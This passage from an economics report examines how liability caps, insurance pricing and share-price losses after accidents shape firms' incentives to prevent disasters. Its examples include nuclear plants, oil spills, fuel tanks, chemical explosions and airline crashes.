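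The size of the assessment matters so little because the system only slightly reduces the owner's own risk of an accident. If it cuts that risk by 0.003 percentage points a year, raising the assessment by $100 million makes the system worth only $3,000 more a year to the owner. A discount for safer plants saves the owner money after an accident at any reactor in the country. With 100 reactors, the chance of that is about 3% a year, a thousand times the reduction in the owner's own risk. The owner therefore has much more reason to act if the charge falls as the plant becomes safer than if the charge is simply larger.

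Dubin and Rothwell chose the 10% reduction in risk as an illustration, and owners would install a more effective system sooner. If customers paid the assessments, both the level and the slope would matter less. Discounts for some owners mean higher charges for others, and someone has to rate the safety of every plant. Dubin and Rothwell suggest relying on the ratings that private nuclear insurers already use to adjust their premiums.

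Utilities also may not calculate this finely. Peter Huber and Donnamarie McCarthy wrote in 1986 that engineers and financial analysts couldn't make such calculations. Dubin and Rothwell reply that executives can behave as the model predicts without being able to explain why. In a separate study, they found that utilities whose plants had more failures and operating errors installed the new displays sooner. This fits the model, but those utilities may have acted sooner because the NRC pressed them harder.

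Congress raised the assessment the next year, but under the present system, according to the NRC, the maximum share is the same for every reactor, regardless of how safe it is.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

The usual argument for calling the liability cap a subsidy is that, without it, owners would have to pay for damage above the cap or insure against it. In *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), Heyes and Liston-Heyes add that the cap encourages companies to build too many reactors. They quote a vice-president of a Canadian utility who called Canada's cap a prerequisite for building the utility's nuclear plant.

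The size of the subsidy is hard to estimate because severe accidents are rare. In 1990, Dubin and Rothwell estimated it by fitting a curve to insurance premiums, which roughly reflect what insurers expect to pay in the first layer, and to expert estimates of the chance of a very large accident. They put the subsidy at $60 million a year per reactor before the 1988 increase and $21 million after it.

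Heyes and Liston-Heyes correct the earlier calculation, which assumed that the private policy paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage. The policy actually pays for the first $160 million of damage from any accident, which reduces the estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million. For a large modern reactor, $2.3 million a year is about 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cap has more than doubled since then, though inflation accounts for much of the increase.

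Even the corrected figures deserve little confidence. The same method applied to a Canadian reactor gave a subsidy of anywhere from C$0.7 million to C$208 million a year, depending on which experts were right. Raising the assumed damage of the worst accident tenfold, from C$10 billion to C$100 billion, raised the subsidy more than tenfold, but raising the assumed chance of a C$10 billion accident tenfold raised it only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. This odd result suggests that the estimates depend mostly on the shape of the fitted curve. Premiums are also a poor guide to expected losses. Dubin and Rothwell noted in 1987 that premiums implied a chance of a serious accident at least thirty times the NRC's estimate, perhaps because insurers' overheads were so high.

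Benjamin Zycher of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, denies that the cap is a subsidy. In *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (The Hill, 2016), he argues that neighbors can also reduce the harm by living or building elsewhere. If owners had to compensate everyone in full, he says, too many people would settle near reactors, just as full government payments for storm damage lead to too much building in hurricane zones.

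Zycher has a point about efficiency, but it doesn't settle whether the cap is a subsidy. An owner has lower costs when its neighbors bear part of its risk, whether or not they should have moved. The argument is also weaker in practice because the act already compensates neighbors for the first $16 billion. The cap gives them a reason to move only if they fear a larger disaster and expect no help from Congress. Zycher accepts that the cap would serve no purpose if the government always compensated victims.

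Another reply is that the cap hardly affects safety, because owners lose so much on their own site that even one that cared only about its own money would try hard to avoid a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Dubin and Rothwell put the cleanup of the damaged reactor at $1 billion, and the utility arranged $412 million of credit to pay for replacement power. In their simulation, the owner loses $100 million a year. Over only ten years, that loss would have a present value of about $850 million, eight times the largest assessment they considered.

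The NRC has since weakened that incentive a little by requiring owners to carry $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites, because it was concerned that an owner might not be able to afford the cleanup.

The risk of losing the plant gives a reactor owner good reason to prevent a meltdown but little reason to contain one, because once the core has melted, the plant is lost whether or not radioactive material escapes. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that an owner whose liability has reached the cap has no financial reason to stop the accident from getting worse. For example, the filtered vents that the NRC decided not to require would do little to protect the owner's investment, since most of what they protect belongs to the neighbors. For equipment of that kind, the cap probably matters more than the average subsidy figures suggest.

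### Unlimited liability and the oil spill cap

Removing the cap would not necessarily make owners pay. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, although Heyes and Liston-Heyes list it among the countries with caps. Japanese law limits only the insurance or other security that an operator must hold, which was ¥120 billion per site at the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over 80 times that amount, which it couldn't have raised alone. The government set up a fund to pay for the compensation, required the other nuclear operators to contribute to it, and took control of the company in 2012. The fund resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson, but Japan set it up after the accident.

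In the United States, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires the company responsible for an offshore well to pay the whole cost of removing spilled oil, but caps what it owes for other damage, such as lost fishing income. The cap was $75 million when BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and it is now about $168 million. The cap doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and the disaster cost it more than $60 billion.

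The exceptions to the oil spill cap give companies a reason to follow the rules. Price-Anderson provides no such reason, since a nuclear owner keeps its cap however careless it was. A large driller can't count on the oil spill cap, because a close investigation of a major spill is likely to find a broken rule. For a small driller, the cap matters less than its own assets. The law requires offshore operators to show they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, well under 1% of what the Macondo spill cost BP.

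After that spill, some senators proposed raising the cap to $10 billion. Opponents objected that only the largest oil companies could then afford to drill. This is a real drawback, which Shavell warned of in 2005. But when the bond requirement in Texas drove out many small companies, most of their production went to larger companies that polluted less.

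## Insurers as private safety regulators

Bond sellers in Texas seem to have made the state's oil industry safer partly by refusing to deal with its worst operators. Insurers can also refuse customers, charge careless firms more, send engineers to inspect plants, or cover only firms that take certain precautions. But insurance creates moral hazard, so buying it makes a firm safer only if the insurer's efforts more than make up for the care the firm no longer takes.

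The hypothetical plant from the first section gives a sense of how much the insurer has to do. Suppose the law makes the plant buy cover for the full $10 billion of harm. When the plant prevents a dollar of expected harm, its insurer saves a dollar, but the plant gains only what the insurer takes off the premium. If the insurer passes on a share s of each dollar, the plant picks the x that minimizes x + s × p(x) × $10 billion, which works out to

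x = $10 million × ln(10s).

| Share of the saving passed on | Yearly safety spending | Chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $23.0 million | 0.10% |
| 50% | $16.1 million | 0.20% |
| 20% | $6.9 million | 0.50% |
| 10% or less | nothing | 1.00% |

Without insurance, a plant with $2 billion in assets spends $6.9 million on safety. Compulsory cover therefore makes it safer only if the insurer passes on more than 20 cents of each dollar. A plant with $10 billion in assets spends $23 million without insurance. Cover can't improve on that, and an insurer that passes on less than the full dollar reduces that spending.

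### The insurer's tools

The simplest tool is a deductible, which leaves the firm to pay the first part of any loss. If the hypothetical plant has a $2 billion deductible, equal to everything it owns, it has as much to lose as it did before it bought insurance, so it spends $6.9 million on safety even if its premium never changes. In this model, a deductible can limit moral hazard but can't make the firm more careful than it was without insurance.

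To encourage firms to spend on safety, insurers have to tie premiums or coverage to how the firms behave. Under experience rating, they base a firm's premium on its own claims record. They can also inspect the plant and charge less if they judge it safe. Some refuse cover unless the firm takes certain precautions, such as installing sprinklers.

Insurers can also refuse to pay a claim if the firm lied about its precautions. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue defend this practice in a Cato Institute article condensed from their paper *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that checking every application closely would cost too much, so insurers should mainly investigate the few customers who later make a claim. This works well when the customer is insuring its own building, but when the harm falls on neighbors, refusing the claim can leave them uncompensated, and the firm still loses no more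 than it owns.

Insurers also pay for safety research. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. A single driver would not pay for such tests, but insurers save money if the tests lead to safer cars.

Insurers often know enough to order firms to make specific changes, but they seldom do. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) suggests that one reason is the fear of lawsuits. Courts in many states allow people hurt in an accident to sue an insurer that inspected the site carelessly, but not one that never inspected it. Some states have exempted insurers from these lawsuits. Logue points out that the threat of being sued also gives insurers that do inspect a reason to be careful, so it isn't obvious whether the exemptions increase safety.

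### Experience rating in workers' compensation

Nearly every American state requires employers to insure their workers against injury on the job, whoever was at fault. The insurer starts with a standard rate for the industry and adjusts it according to the employer's claims over several past years. A large employer's own record determines most of its premium, while the smallest employers pay the standard rate.

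The weight on the employer's record is roughly the s in the formula. A small firm whose record gets a weight of 10% saves about 10 cents in premiums for each dollar of claims it prevents. At a weight of 90%, it would save about 90 cents. Insurers have good reason to give small firms' records little weight. Hallowell and colleagues found that in construction, a firm's injury count over a few years is mostly luck, so an insurer that relied on it would mainly be charging firms for bad luck.

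If experience rating works, large employers should respond more strongly than small ones when injuries become more expensive. John Ruser tested this in the 1980s using differences between states in benefits for injured workers. Reported injuries were more common where benefits were higher, perhaps because workers were more willing to file claims, but the increase was smaller among large employers. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated that the rate of fatal accidents at work would be up to a third higher without workers' compensation.

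The usual objection is that an employer's premium depends on claims, not injuries, so an employer can lower it by contesting claims, discouraging workers from filing them, or bringing injured workers back early on light duties. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and found that employers with more at stake did more to improve safety but also managed claims more aggressively. Part of the fall in claims at highly rated firms therefore probably doesn't reflect a fall in injuries.

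Moore and Viscusi's result is less open to this objection, because a death is hard to hide. But every state already had workers' compensation, so their estimate of what would happen without it goes well beyond their data.

Experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims, does little to prevent disasters because most plants have never had one. Two refineries that have never had an explosion have the same record, even if one is five times as likely as the other to explode next year. To tell them apart, the insurer would have to rely on its engineers' inspections.

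### Underground fuel tanks

The best evidence that insurers' pricing affects accidents comes from gas stations. Until about 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks were made of bare steel, which rusts and eventually lets fuel leak into the groundwater. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to show they could pay for leaks, either by buying at least $1 million of private insurance or by joining a state fund with similar coverage.

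Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up such funds, each of which charged every station the same whatever the condition of its tanks. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own, leaving station owners to buy private insurance priced according to their risk.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed individual gas stations in Michigan and neighboring states over 14 years. After Michigan moved from a state fund to private insurance, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved roughly $400 million, at an average cleanup cost of $125,000. Private insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace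 old tanks before they leaked.

Suppose replacing a tank cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 3% to 1%. At $125,000 per cleanup, that lowers the expected cleanup cost by $2,500 a year. The owner keeps this saving if the insurance premium matches the risk, but kept none of it under the state funds.

Comparisons of insured firms are often biased because risky firms are more eager to buy insurance, but that bias is unlikely here. Taxpayers subsidized the state funds, so every owner was better off joining one where it existed, and no state let careful owners sort themselves into private insurance. When Michigan closed its fund, it also expected a worse leak problem than its neighbors, so leaks there probably were not about to fall anyway.

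The measure of leaks is less certain because owners report their own leaks, and an owner with private insurance may worry that a report will raise its premium. Yin and colleagues note that the fine for failing to report was $11,000 a day, though that deters only owners who expect to be caught. Some owners may also have hurried to report old leaks while Michigan's fund was still paying, which would make later years look better.

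Because Michigan replaced flat-price insurance with insurance priced by risk, the result doesn't show that insured stations are safer than uninsured ones. There is reason to expect this, though, since cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station will ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines after a leak don't deter owners who can go bankrupt, and that owners ignore tank maintenance rules when regulators rarely check. An insurer collects its premium before any leak, so owners can't avoid paying it by going bankrupt afterward.

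### Boilers and factories

Insurers inspected industrial plants long before most governments did. In 1835, the Rhode Island mill owner Zachariah Allen asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had made his mill more resistant to fire. The insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners formed a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. They inspected each other's mills and turned away owners with poor fire protection. FM, the company that grew out of this and similar mutuals, still sends engineers to its customers' sites and runs large fire tests.

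The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, the year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people. Its customers paid for regular inspections as much as for insurance.

Both companies attracted careful owners and rejected careless ones, so a low rate of fires or explosions among their customers doesn't show how much the companies themselves reduced accidents. But their history shows that an insurer can profitably spend a lot on inspection when a single accident is expensive and an engineer can see the danger in advance.

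### Nuclear insurers

Nuclear plants are the hardest test of insurers as safety regulators, because insurers have almost no accidents to learn from. Two organizations insure American reactors. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, provides the first layer of coverage for harm to the public under the Price-Anderson scheme. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the utilities, covers damage to the plants.

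In the 1980s, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) charged an average of about $800,000 a year per reactor. After a plant's first two years, ANI could cut the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30% based on the plant's radiation exposure, regulatory record and other signs of safety, according to Dubin and Rothwell. The difference between the best and worst ratings was therefore about $400,000 a year. ANI also held back part of each premium and refunded it after ten years if claims across the industry had been low.

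Dubin and Rothwell's finding that premiums implied a far higher accident risk than the NRC's estimate rests on two assumptions: that administration took up 60% of the premium, and that a serious accident would cost ANI $35 million on average. The yearly chance of such an accident would then be

0.4 × $800,000 / $35 million ≈ 0.9%,

compared with the NRC's 0.03% for a meltdown. An earlier study, from 1981, put the figure implied by premiums at 1 in 400 a year, when the official estimate was 1 in 20,000. Trout cites a later NRC analysis of actual events as evidence that the insurers were closer to the truth.

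That may have been true of 1970s reactors, but the insurers' figure looks too high for the years since. At 1 in 400, a hundred reactors would have a serious accident every four years, but no US commercial power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. The worldwide rate has been about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is a tenth of the insurers' estimate and five times the official one. The ten-year refunds also suggest that ANI charged more than it needed. In 1983, it returned 37% of the premiums it had collected in 1973.

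The more a premium falls when a plant becomes safer, the more reason its owner has to spend on safety. On Dubin and Rothwell's assumptions, American Nuclear Insurers expected to pay about $320,000 a year in claims per reactor, less than the $400,000 difference in premium between its best and worst ratings. That incentive was strong relative to the expected claims, but the policy covered only the first $160 million of harm. Utilities could also usually pass their premiums on to customers, which weakened the incentive further.

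ANI still works in much the same way. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds surcharges to premiums based on what the inspections find. Trout reports that ANI's ratings agree with NRC reports and with the safety index of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body the utilities set up after Three Mile Island. He takes this as evidence that ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. INPO keeps its index mostly private, so ANI is unlikely to have copied it.

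NEIL also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Its members have a direct interest in how other members run their plants, because they own the company that pays for the damage. In 2009, a containment wall cracked during work at the Crystal River reactor in Florida, which never reopened. NEIL paid its owner $835 million.

Members also bear part of their own losses. In the 1980s, NEIL paid for replacement power only after a reactor had been shut for 26 weeks. Dubin and Rothwell put the cost of replacement power at $510 million a year, so an owner would pay about $255 million before the insurance began, although state regulators might let it charge customers for most of that.

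Nobody has been able to isolate the effect of the insurers, ANI and NEIL, on reactor safety, because INPO and the NRC monitor the same plants.

### Could insurers replace regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can replace some government regulation, and often do it better, because they have better information and lose money if they misjudge a risk. A safety rule applies to every plant whether or not it makes sense there. An insurer only has to put a price on the reduction in risk, and each firm can then decide whether the precaution is worth buying. This would answer Shavell's objection that regulators don't know how each plant's risk responds to spending.

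Their main examples are familiar kinds of insurance:

- **Product liability.** Insurers examine how a manufacturer designs and tests its products before setting a price.
- **Workers' compensation.** Insurers advise employers on how to reorganize work, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that experience rating has improved safety, especially at larger firms.
- **Homes.** Insurers give discounts for sprinklers and storm shutters and helped write many fire codes.
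- **Cars.** Insurers often give a 20% discount for a tracking device that deters thieves, including thieves who might have stolen someone else's car.

Most of these show that insurers try to reduce losses, not that they succeed. Catherine Sharkey, who reviewed the paper favorably for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, noted that some of its claims still needed testing. Car insurance provides one test. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect more dangerous driving in states with "no-fault" insurance, where a driver's insurer pays for less of the harm the driver does to others. Trout reports that the many studies comparing these states with the rest have found no conclusive evidence of more accidents.

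In another, more favorable car study, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitoring started.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think the case for insurers as regulators is much too optimistic. They accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but argue that most of what insurers do only limits the moral hazard that insurance created. They regard a deductible, for instance, as just the part of the risk that the firm didn't insure. They are right on the numbers for the invented plant, although Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behavior a good deal in practice.

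Abraham and Schwarcz point out that an insurer has little reason to invest in making a customer safer if a competitor can then offer that customer a lower premium.

Cyber insurance, which covers the cost of hacking and data theft, supports the critics. Insurers paid out about 32% of premiums in claims in 2017, despite two large attacks that year, so their prices were high enough overall. But an insurer can be profitable while charging careful and careless companies the same, in which case the careful ones save nothing on premiums. Trout says the profits are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

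Cyber insurers can also make security worse. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff describe insurers hiring lawyers after an attack to keep damaging findings out of written reports. This protects the company in court but makes it harder for the company and others to learn what went wrong. A study of insurance against discrimination lawsuits similarly found that insurers coached employers mainly on how to avoid being sued.

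### When insurance makes firms safer

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, tries to explain why insurers seem to improve safety in some examples but not in others. He first considers why a firm might be careless without insurance. It may own too little to pay for its accidents, expect the government to rescue it, or have managers who ignore rare dangers. If none of these applies, insurance has no carelessness to correct.

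He then asks how much of the possible gain an insurer is likely to achieve, given the moral hazard it also creates. That depends mainly on these conditions:

| Condition | Insurance is more likely to help | Insurance is less likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The customers | A few large firms with good records | Many small firms or consumers |
| The risk | Rare and severe, with quick claims | Small and frequent, or slow to appear |
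| The insurer | A specialist, or a mutual owned by its customers | A general insurer, or the firm's own insurance subsidiary |
| The market | One or a few insurers, which keep the gains from safety research | Many insurers, which can free-ride on each other's research |
| Liability law | Clear and strict | Vague, so that a good legal defense is cheaper than safety |

Reactor insurance meets most of these conditions, but asbestos insurance met few of them. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when many of the firms had closed and it was too late to raise their premiums. People in the industry also told Trout that insurers scrutinize policies above roughly $100 million far more than smaller ones. However, he thinks a single dominant insurer could be harmful under a negligence rule. Courts often judge care by what is normal in the industry, so the insurer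 would gain from keeping normal precautions modest.

The fuel tank result fits this scheme awkwardly. Gas stations are mostly small businesses, and a typical leak costs about $100,000, compared with Trout's $100 million, yet leaks fell by a fifth. Perhaps the flat-price funds had been so bad for safety that any link between price and risk would help. Trout expects funds like these to create the worst moral hazard. An insurer can also learn most of what it needs from a tank's age and material, which probably helped. Whether an insurer can cheaply observe a precaution may matter more than the size of the firm or the accident.

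Insurers must also have anticipated a danger before their premiums can encourage firms to guard against it. Trout finds that they price known catastrophes reasonably well, even when the odds are very uncertain, but do poorly with unfamiliar ones. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, so an airport that improved its security saved nothing on that part of its premium. After the attacks, the price of each dollar of cover at O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold.

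## Share prices, customers and reputation after accidents

Even a well-insured company bears some of the losses from an accident. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* lists higher premiums in later years, lost sales, higher wages and damage to reputation as losses that no policy covers. Company accounts rarely show these losses separately, so researchers estimate them from the share price, which falls when investors expect lower profits.

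### How an event study works

An event study compares what a share did after some news with what it would probably have done anyway. The researcher first uses several months of earlier prices to work out how the share usually moves with the whole market. Suppose it moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market rises 0.5% on the day of an explosion. The share should then rise 0.6%. If it falls 1.4% instead, its abnormal return that day is

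−1.4% − 0.6% = −2.0%.

Researchers add up the abnormal returns in the few days after an accident and multiply the total by the company's market value before the accident. For a company worth $50 billion, a 2% loss is $1 billion.

That figure is the investors' estimate of everything the accident will cost the company after insurance. It is accurate only if investors judge the accident quickly and correctly, and if no other news about the company comes out on the same days. The method also needs a share price, so it can't measure losses at the small private companies that are most likely to be judgment-proof.

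### Explosions at chemical plants and refineries

In *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010) searched newspapers for reports of explosions at chemical plants and refineries worldwide between 1990 and 2005. They found about 200 and dropped two-thirds because the company responsible had no traded shares, which left 64 accidents at 38 companies.

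The average abnormal loss was 0.8% on the day of the explosion and 1.3% by the end of the next day, or about $306 million. Individual shares move so much from day to day that only ten of the 64 accidents were followed by a loss too large to put down to chance. The average is more reliable because much of this movement cancels out across accidents.

Worse accidents cost shareholders more. Over three days, each death or serious injury was associated with an additional loss of $164 million (95% confidence interval $86 million to $242 million), and a toxic release with an additional $1 billion ($190 million to $1.82 billion). Companies that had already had several accidents also lost more. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna suggest that investors attribute an accident to bad luck when a company's record is good.

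The amounts per casualty and per release are less reliable than they look. At these rates, the average accident in the sample, with 2.6 casualties and a one in four chance of a toxic release, should have cost about $680 million, more than twice the measured average. The estimates also imply that a minor explosion costs shareholders nothing, and they probably depend heavily on a few bad accidents at very large companies. One of the two worst accidents, at a Total subsidiary's plant in Toulouse, happened ten days after the September 11 attacks, when share prices everywhere were unusually volatile.

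### Whether the loss lasts

Some losses in the sample also appeared to grow. Six months after the accident, companies whose explosions released toxic chemicals had lost an additional 12%, while the number of casualties no longer made a detectable difference. But this method is imprecise over six months, because a share whose abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% a day will drift by about 16% over 120 trading days for reasons unrelated to any accident.

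Carpentier and Suret (2015), in *Stock market and deterrence effect*, followed companies' share prices for a year after 161 accidents that made the front page of the *New York Times* over half a century. The average loss lasted, but it came mostly from airlines and from cases in which the government intervened. A year after environmental accidents, the average loss was indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that falls in share prices probably deter such accidents only weakly, although a severe accident at a large company can still destroy a great deal of value.

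The effect was even smaller in a more recent sample. Cherkasova and Zakharova (2024), in *Market Reaction to Environmental Disasters*, studied 80 accidents at 32 oil, chemical, mining and energy companies, mostly between 2000 and 2020. The average abnormal loss over the first 11 trading days was 0.82%. Individual results ranged from a 32% loss to a 30% gain, so the average could easily be due to chance. They found no sign that investors had reacted more strongly over time or after the Paris climate agreement of 2015.

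Averages like these obscure the most important accidents, and measuring over a short period can miss most of the loss. After the Macondo well blew out in April 2010, BP's abnormal loss in Cherkasova and Zakharova's data was 1.4% over the first three trading days, 10% over 11 and 13% over 21. The well leaked for 87 days, and the first official estimates of the flow were far too low. By late June, BP's share price had fallen by more than half.

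Some share price losses seem to reverse. In January 2019, a dam at a Brazilian iron ore mine owned by Vale collapsed and killed more than 250 people. Vale's shares in New York fell 8% that day and 18% on the next trading day, but by July they were back in their earlier range. Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021), in *Shareholders and the environment*, conclude that the disaster did no substantial damage to Vale's value. That conclusion may go too far, because the price of iron ore had risen by about half, partly because the disaster reduced supply, which helped every producer. Vale's shareholders could have recovered their losses and still done worse than shareholders in other mining companies.

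The same review covers 139 event studies of environmental news of all kinds, including accidents, lawsuits and new regulations. After harmful events, the average loss was about 2% and the median 0.6%.

### News coverage

If shareholders mainly feared bad publicity, they should lose the most after the accidents that get the most coverage. This is hard to test directly because worse accidents both get more coverage and cost more. Laguna (2009), in *Unexpected Media Coverage and Stock Market Outcomes*, looked for differences in coverage that had nothing to do with the accident. One source was the amount of other news that day, measured by the minutes that television newscasts gave to their top three stories. An explosion on election day gets less coverage than the same explosion on a quiet day.

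Among accidents of similar severity, those with heavier news coverage were followed by smaller share-price losses in the first days but lower returns over the next six months. Laguna's explanation is that investors are slow to recognize what damage to a company's public image will cost. The smaller early losses are still puzzling, and the sample is the same small set of explosions. Her other source of variation, how often the company was in the news before the accident, is also weaker, because a company in the news may have other things going on that affect its shares.

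### How much of the loss is reputation

The fall in a company's share price after an accident already includes the fines, damages, cleanup and lost production that investors expect the company to pay for, so adding it to those costs would count them twice. The reputational loss is what remains after subtracting them. If a company loses $650 million in market value and investors expect $500 million in uninsured costs, the reputational loss is $150 million.

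Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly estimated the reputational losses of companies that broke American environmental laws by subtracting legal penalties from shareholder losses. They studied 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report of each violation, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of their 2005 paper by the asset manager Mirova. They could document the fines in 148 of the cases. Shareholders lost about as much as the legal penalties cost the company, so little or none of the loss was reputational. The average fine and damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying was $93.2 million.

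A later replication confirmed the result and found the same pattern in newer cases. Average legal penalties had grown, but they had fallen as a share of the companies' market value.

Exxon's revenue held steady after the Valdez spill, which fits the idea that customers have little reason to leave a company that harms only strangers. When accidents harm third parties, the share price mostly reflects expected legal costs, so it adds little to the pressure the law already puts on firms. If fines are low or victims can't prove their case, shareholders can expect to lose little.

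Major accidents may be different, although it is harder to separate reputational losses from expected legal costs. Union Carbide lost 27% of its market value, about $1 billion, in the month after gas from its plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989, it settled with the Indian government for $470 million. The difference between the two amounts could be reputational loss, or investors may have expected the courts to award more. Either way, shareholders could not have lost more than the $3.5 billion the company was worth, so a company's size limits this loss just as it limits damages.

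### When customers are the ones at risk

Airlines are a better place to look for reputational losses, because their accidents kill their own customers. According to the review by Capelle-Blancard and colleagues, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost a significant amount of market value after crashes caused by pilot error, but not after those caused by aircraft defects. This is consistent with passengers and investors learning something about an airline from its pilots' mistakes. But an airline at fault also faces larger legal claims and higher insurance premiums, so the pattern doesn't prove that passengers stayed away.

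In a 1988 paper, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied 67 crashes of American airliners between 1960 and 1985. They found little or no sign that travelers avoided an airline after a crash while the government controlled fares and routes, and only weak signs after deregulation in 1978. The airline's loss in market value was larger when more people died, but it was not related to the expected drop in sales.

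The loss came to $38,000 per death or serious injury in 1985 dollars. That is roughly $110,000 today, less than 1% of the $13.7 million that the Department of Transportation uses to value preventing a death, and less than a two-thousandth of the inflation-adjusted figure for chemical explosions. The gap is too large to reflect how investors value lives. Insurers pay most of an airline's claims, airlines were small companies compared with oil majors, and an explosion that kills one worker may also destroy a billion-dollar unit. The $164 million figure for chemical explosions therefore measures how bad the accident was in general, not what a company gains by preventing one death.

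Aircraft manufacturers sell to airlines, which know much more about safety than passengers do. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing's shares fell at first, but by March 1, 2019, they were at a record high. On March 10, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. Boeing's shares fell about 11%, or roughly $27 billion in total, in two trading days.

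By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. About $8 billion was compensation for airlines, and most of the rest came from disrupted production. In 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge for $2.5 billion, of which only $244 million was a fine. Its net orders for 2019 were negative, while Airbus, its only large rival, won 768. Lost customer confidence and undelivered aircraft therefore cost Boeing far more than the legal penalties did, the opposite of what Karpoff and colleagues found for pollution. Even so, most airlines kept their MAX orders, in part because Airbus had a waiting list of several years. Boeing would have lost much less if regulators had let the aircraft keep flying, as they did after the first crash.

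### Losses to rivals

An accident can also change what investors think of other companies. The table gives average abnormal returns from studies collected by Capelle-Blancard and Laguna and by Capelle-Blancard and colleagues.

| Accident | Companies with similar operations | Comparison group | Trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Utilities relying heavily on nuclear power: −7.2% | Utilities without nuclear plants: −1.0% | 30 |
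| Bhopal, 1984 | Makers of hazardous chemicals: −1.9% | Other chemical companies: −1.2% | 5 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Companies drilling off the U.S. coast: −5.4% | All 162 companies studied: −1.8% | 8 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | German nuclear companies: −6.4% | German alternative energy companies: +39.6% | 5 |

Among other companies, share prices fell most at those that ran the same kind of operation as the firm that had the accident, which suggests that firms in an industry share a reputation. But part of the loss probably reflects expected regulation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered every utility to install new safety systems, and within days of the Fukushima accident, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to be shut down. Investors would have marked down the shares of a utility facing such orders even if its customers trusted it completely.

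A company's rivals gain after an accident when customers can switch to them and the fault looks specific to that company. After a crash, the airline's direct competitors sometimes gain market value, although the industry as a whole loses value.

When deciding how much to spend on safety, a company has no financial reason to count what an accident would cost other companies. Suppose ten companies are each worth $50 billion, and an explosion at one reduces its value by 1.3% and the value of each of the others by 0.5%. That company loses $650 million, and its nine rivals together lose $2.25 billion. The rivals therefore have a reason to care how the company runs its plants, much as reactor owners do under Price-Anderson, and this can lead an industry to police itself.

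### From a loss to a safety budget

An accident that cuts the value of a $50 billion company by 1.3% costs its shareholders $650 million. If the chance of such an accident is 1% a year, the expected loss is $6.5 million a year, and that is the most the company would pay each year to remove the risk completely. That amount is its whole incentive to prevent the accident, including expected fines and damages.

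With $650 million at stake, the hypothetical plant from the first section is below its $1 billion threshold and would spend nothing on safety. But 1.3% is the average fall in value across accidents that mostly did limited harm. If the owner instead expected a disaster to take 27% off its value, as Bhopal did to Union Carbide, it would have $13.5 billion to lose and would spend $26 million a year. An owner worth $2 billion would lose $540 million from a 27% fall, and would again spend nothing. Share prices can therefore give a large company a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, if its managers believe one could happen, but they give small companies much less reason.

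Managers can also lose their jobs, not just the value of their shares. Vale, BP and Boeing all replaced their chief executives within a year of the accidents described here. A chief executive who expects to be replaced after a disaster may care more about safety than the effect on the share price would suggest, though one who expects to retire in three years may care less.

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna leave open whether the losses they measured are large enough to make managers improve safety. An event study can't be used to determine this because it measures a company's loss, not what it spends afterward.

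Whether investors react to danger before an accident also matters for prevention. R. Makino studied 18 chemical accidents at Japanese companies between 2005 and 2012. According to Cherkasova and Zakharova, share prices fell after the accidents but had not reflected earlier disclosures that a company was running a high risk. If that is generally true, a company that cuts its maintenance budget reports higher profits straight away, and its share price does not reflect the added risk until there is an accident.

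## Profits, debt and who pays for safety

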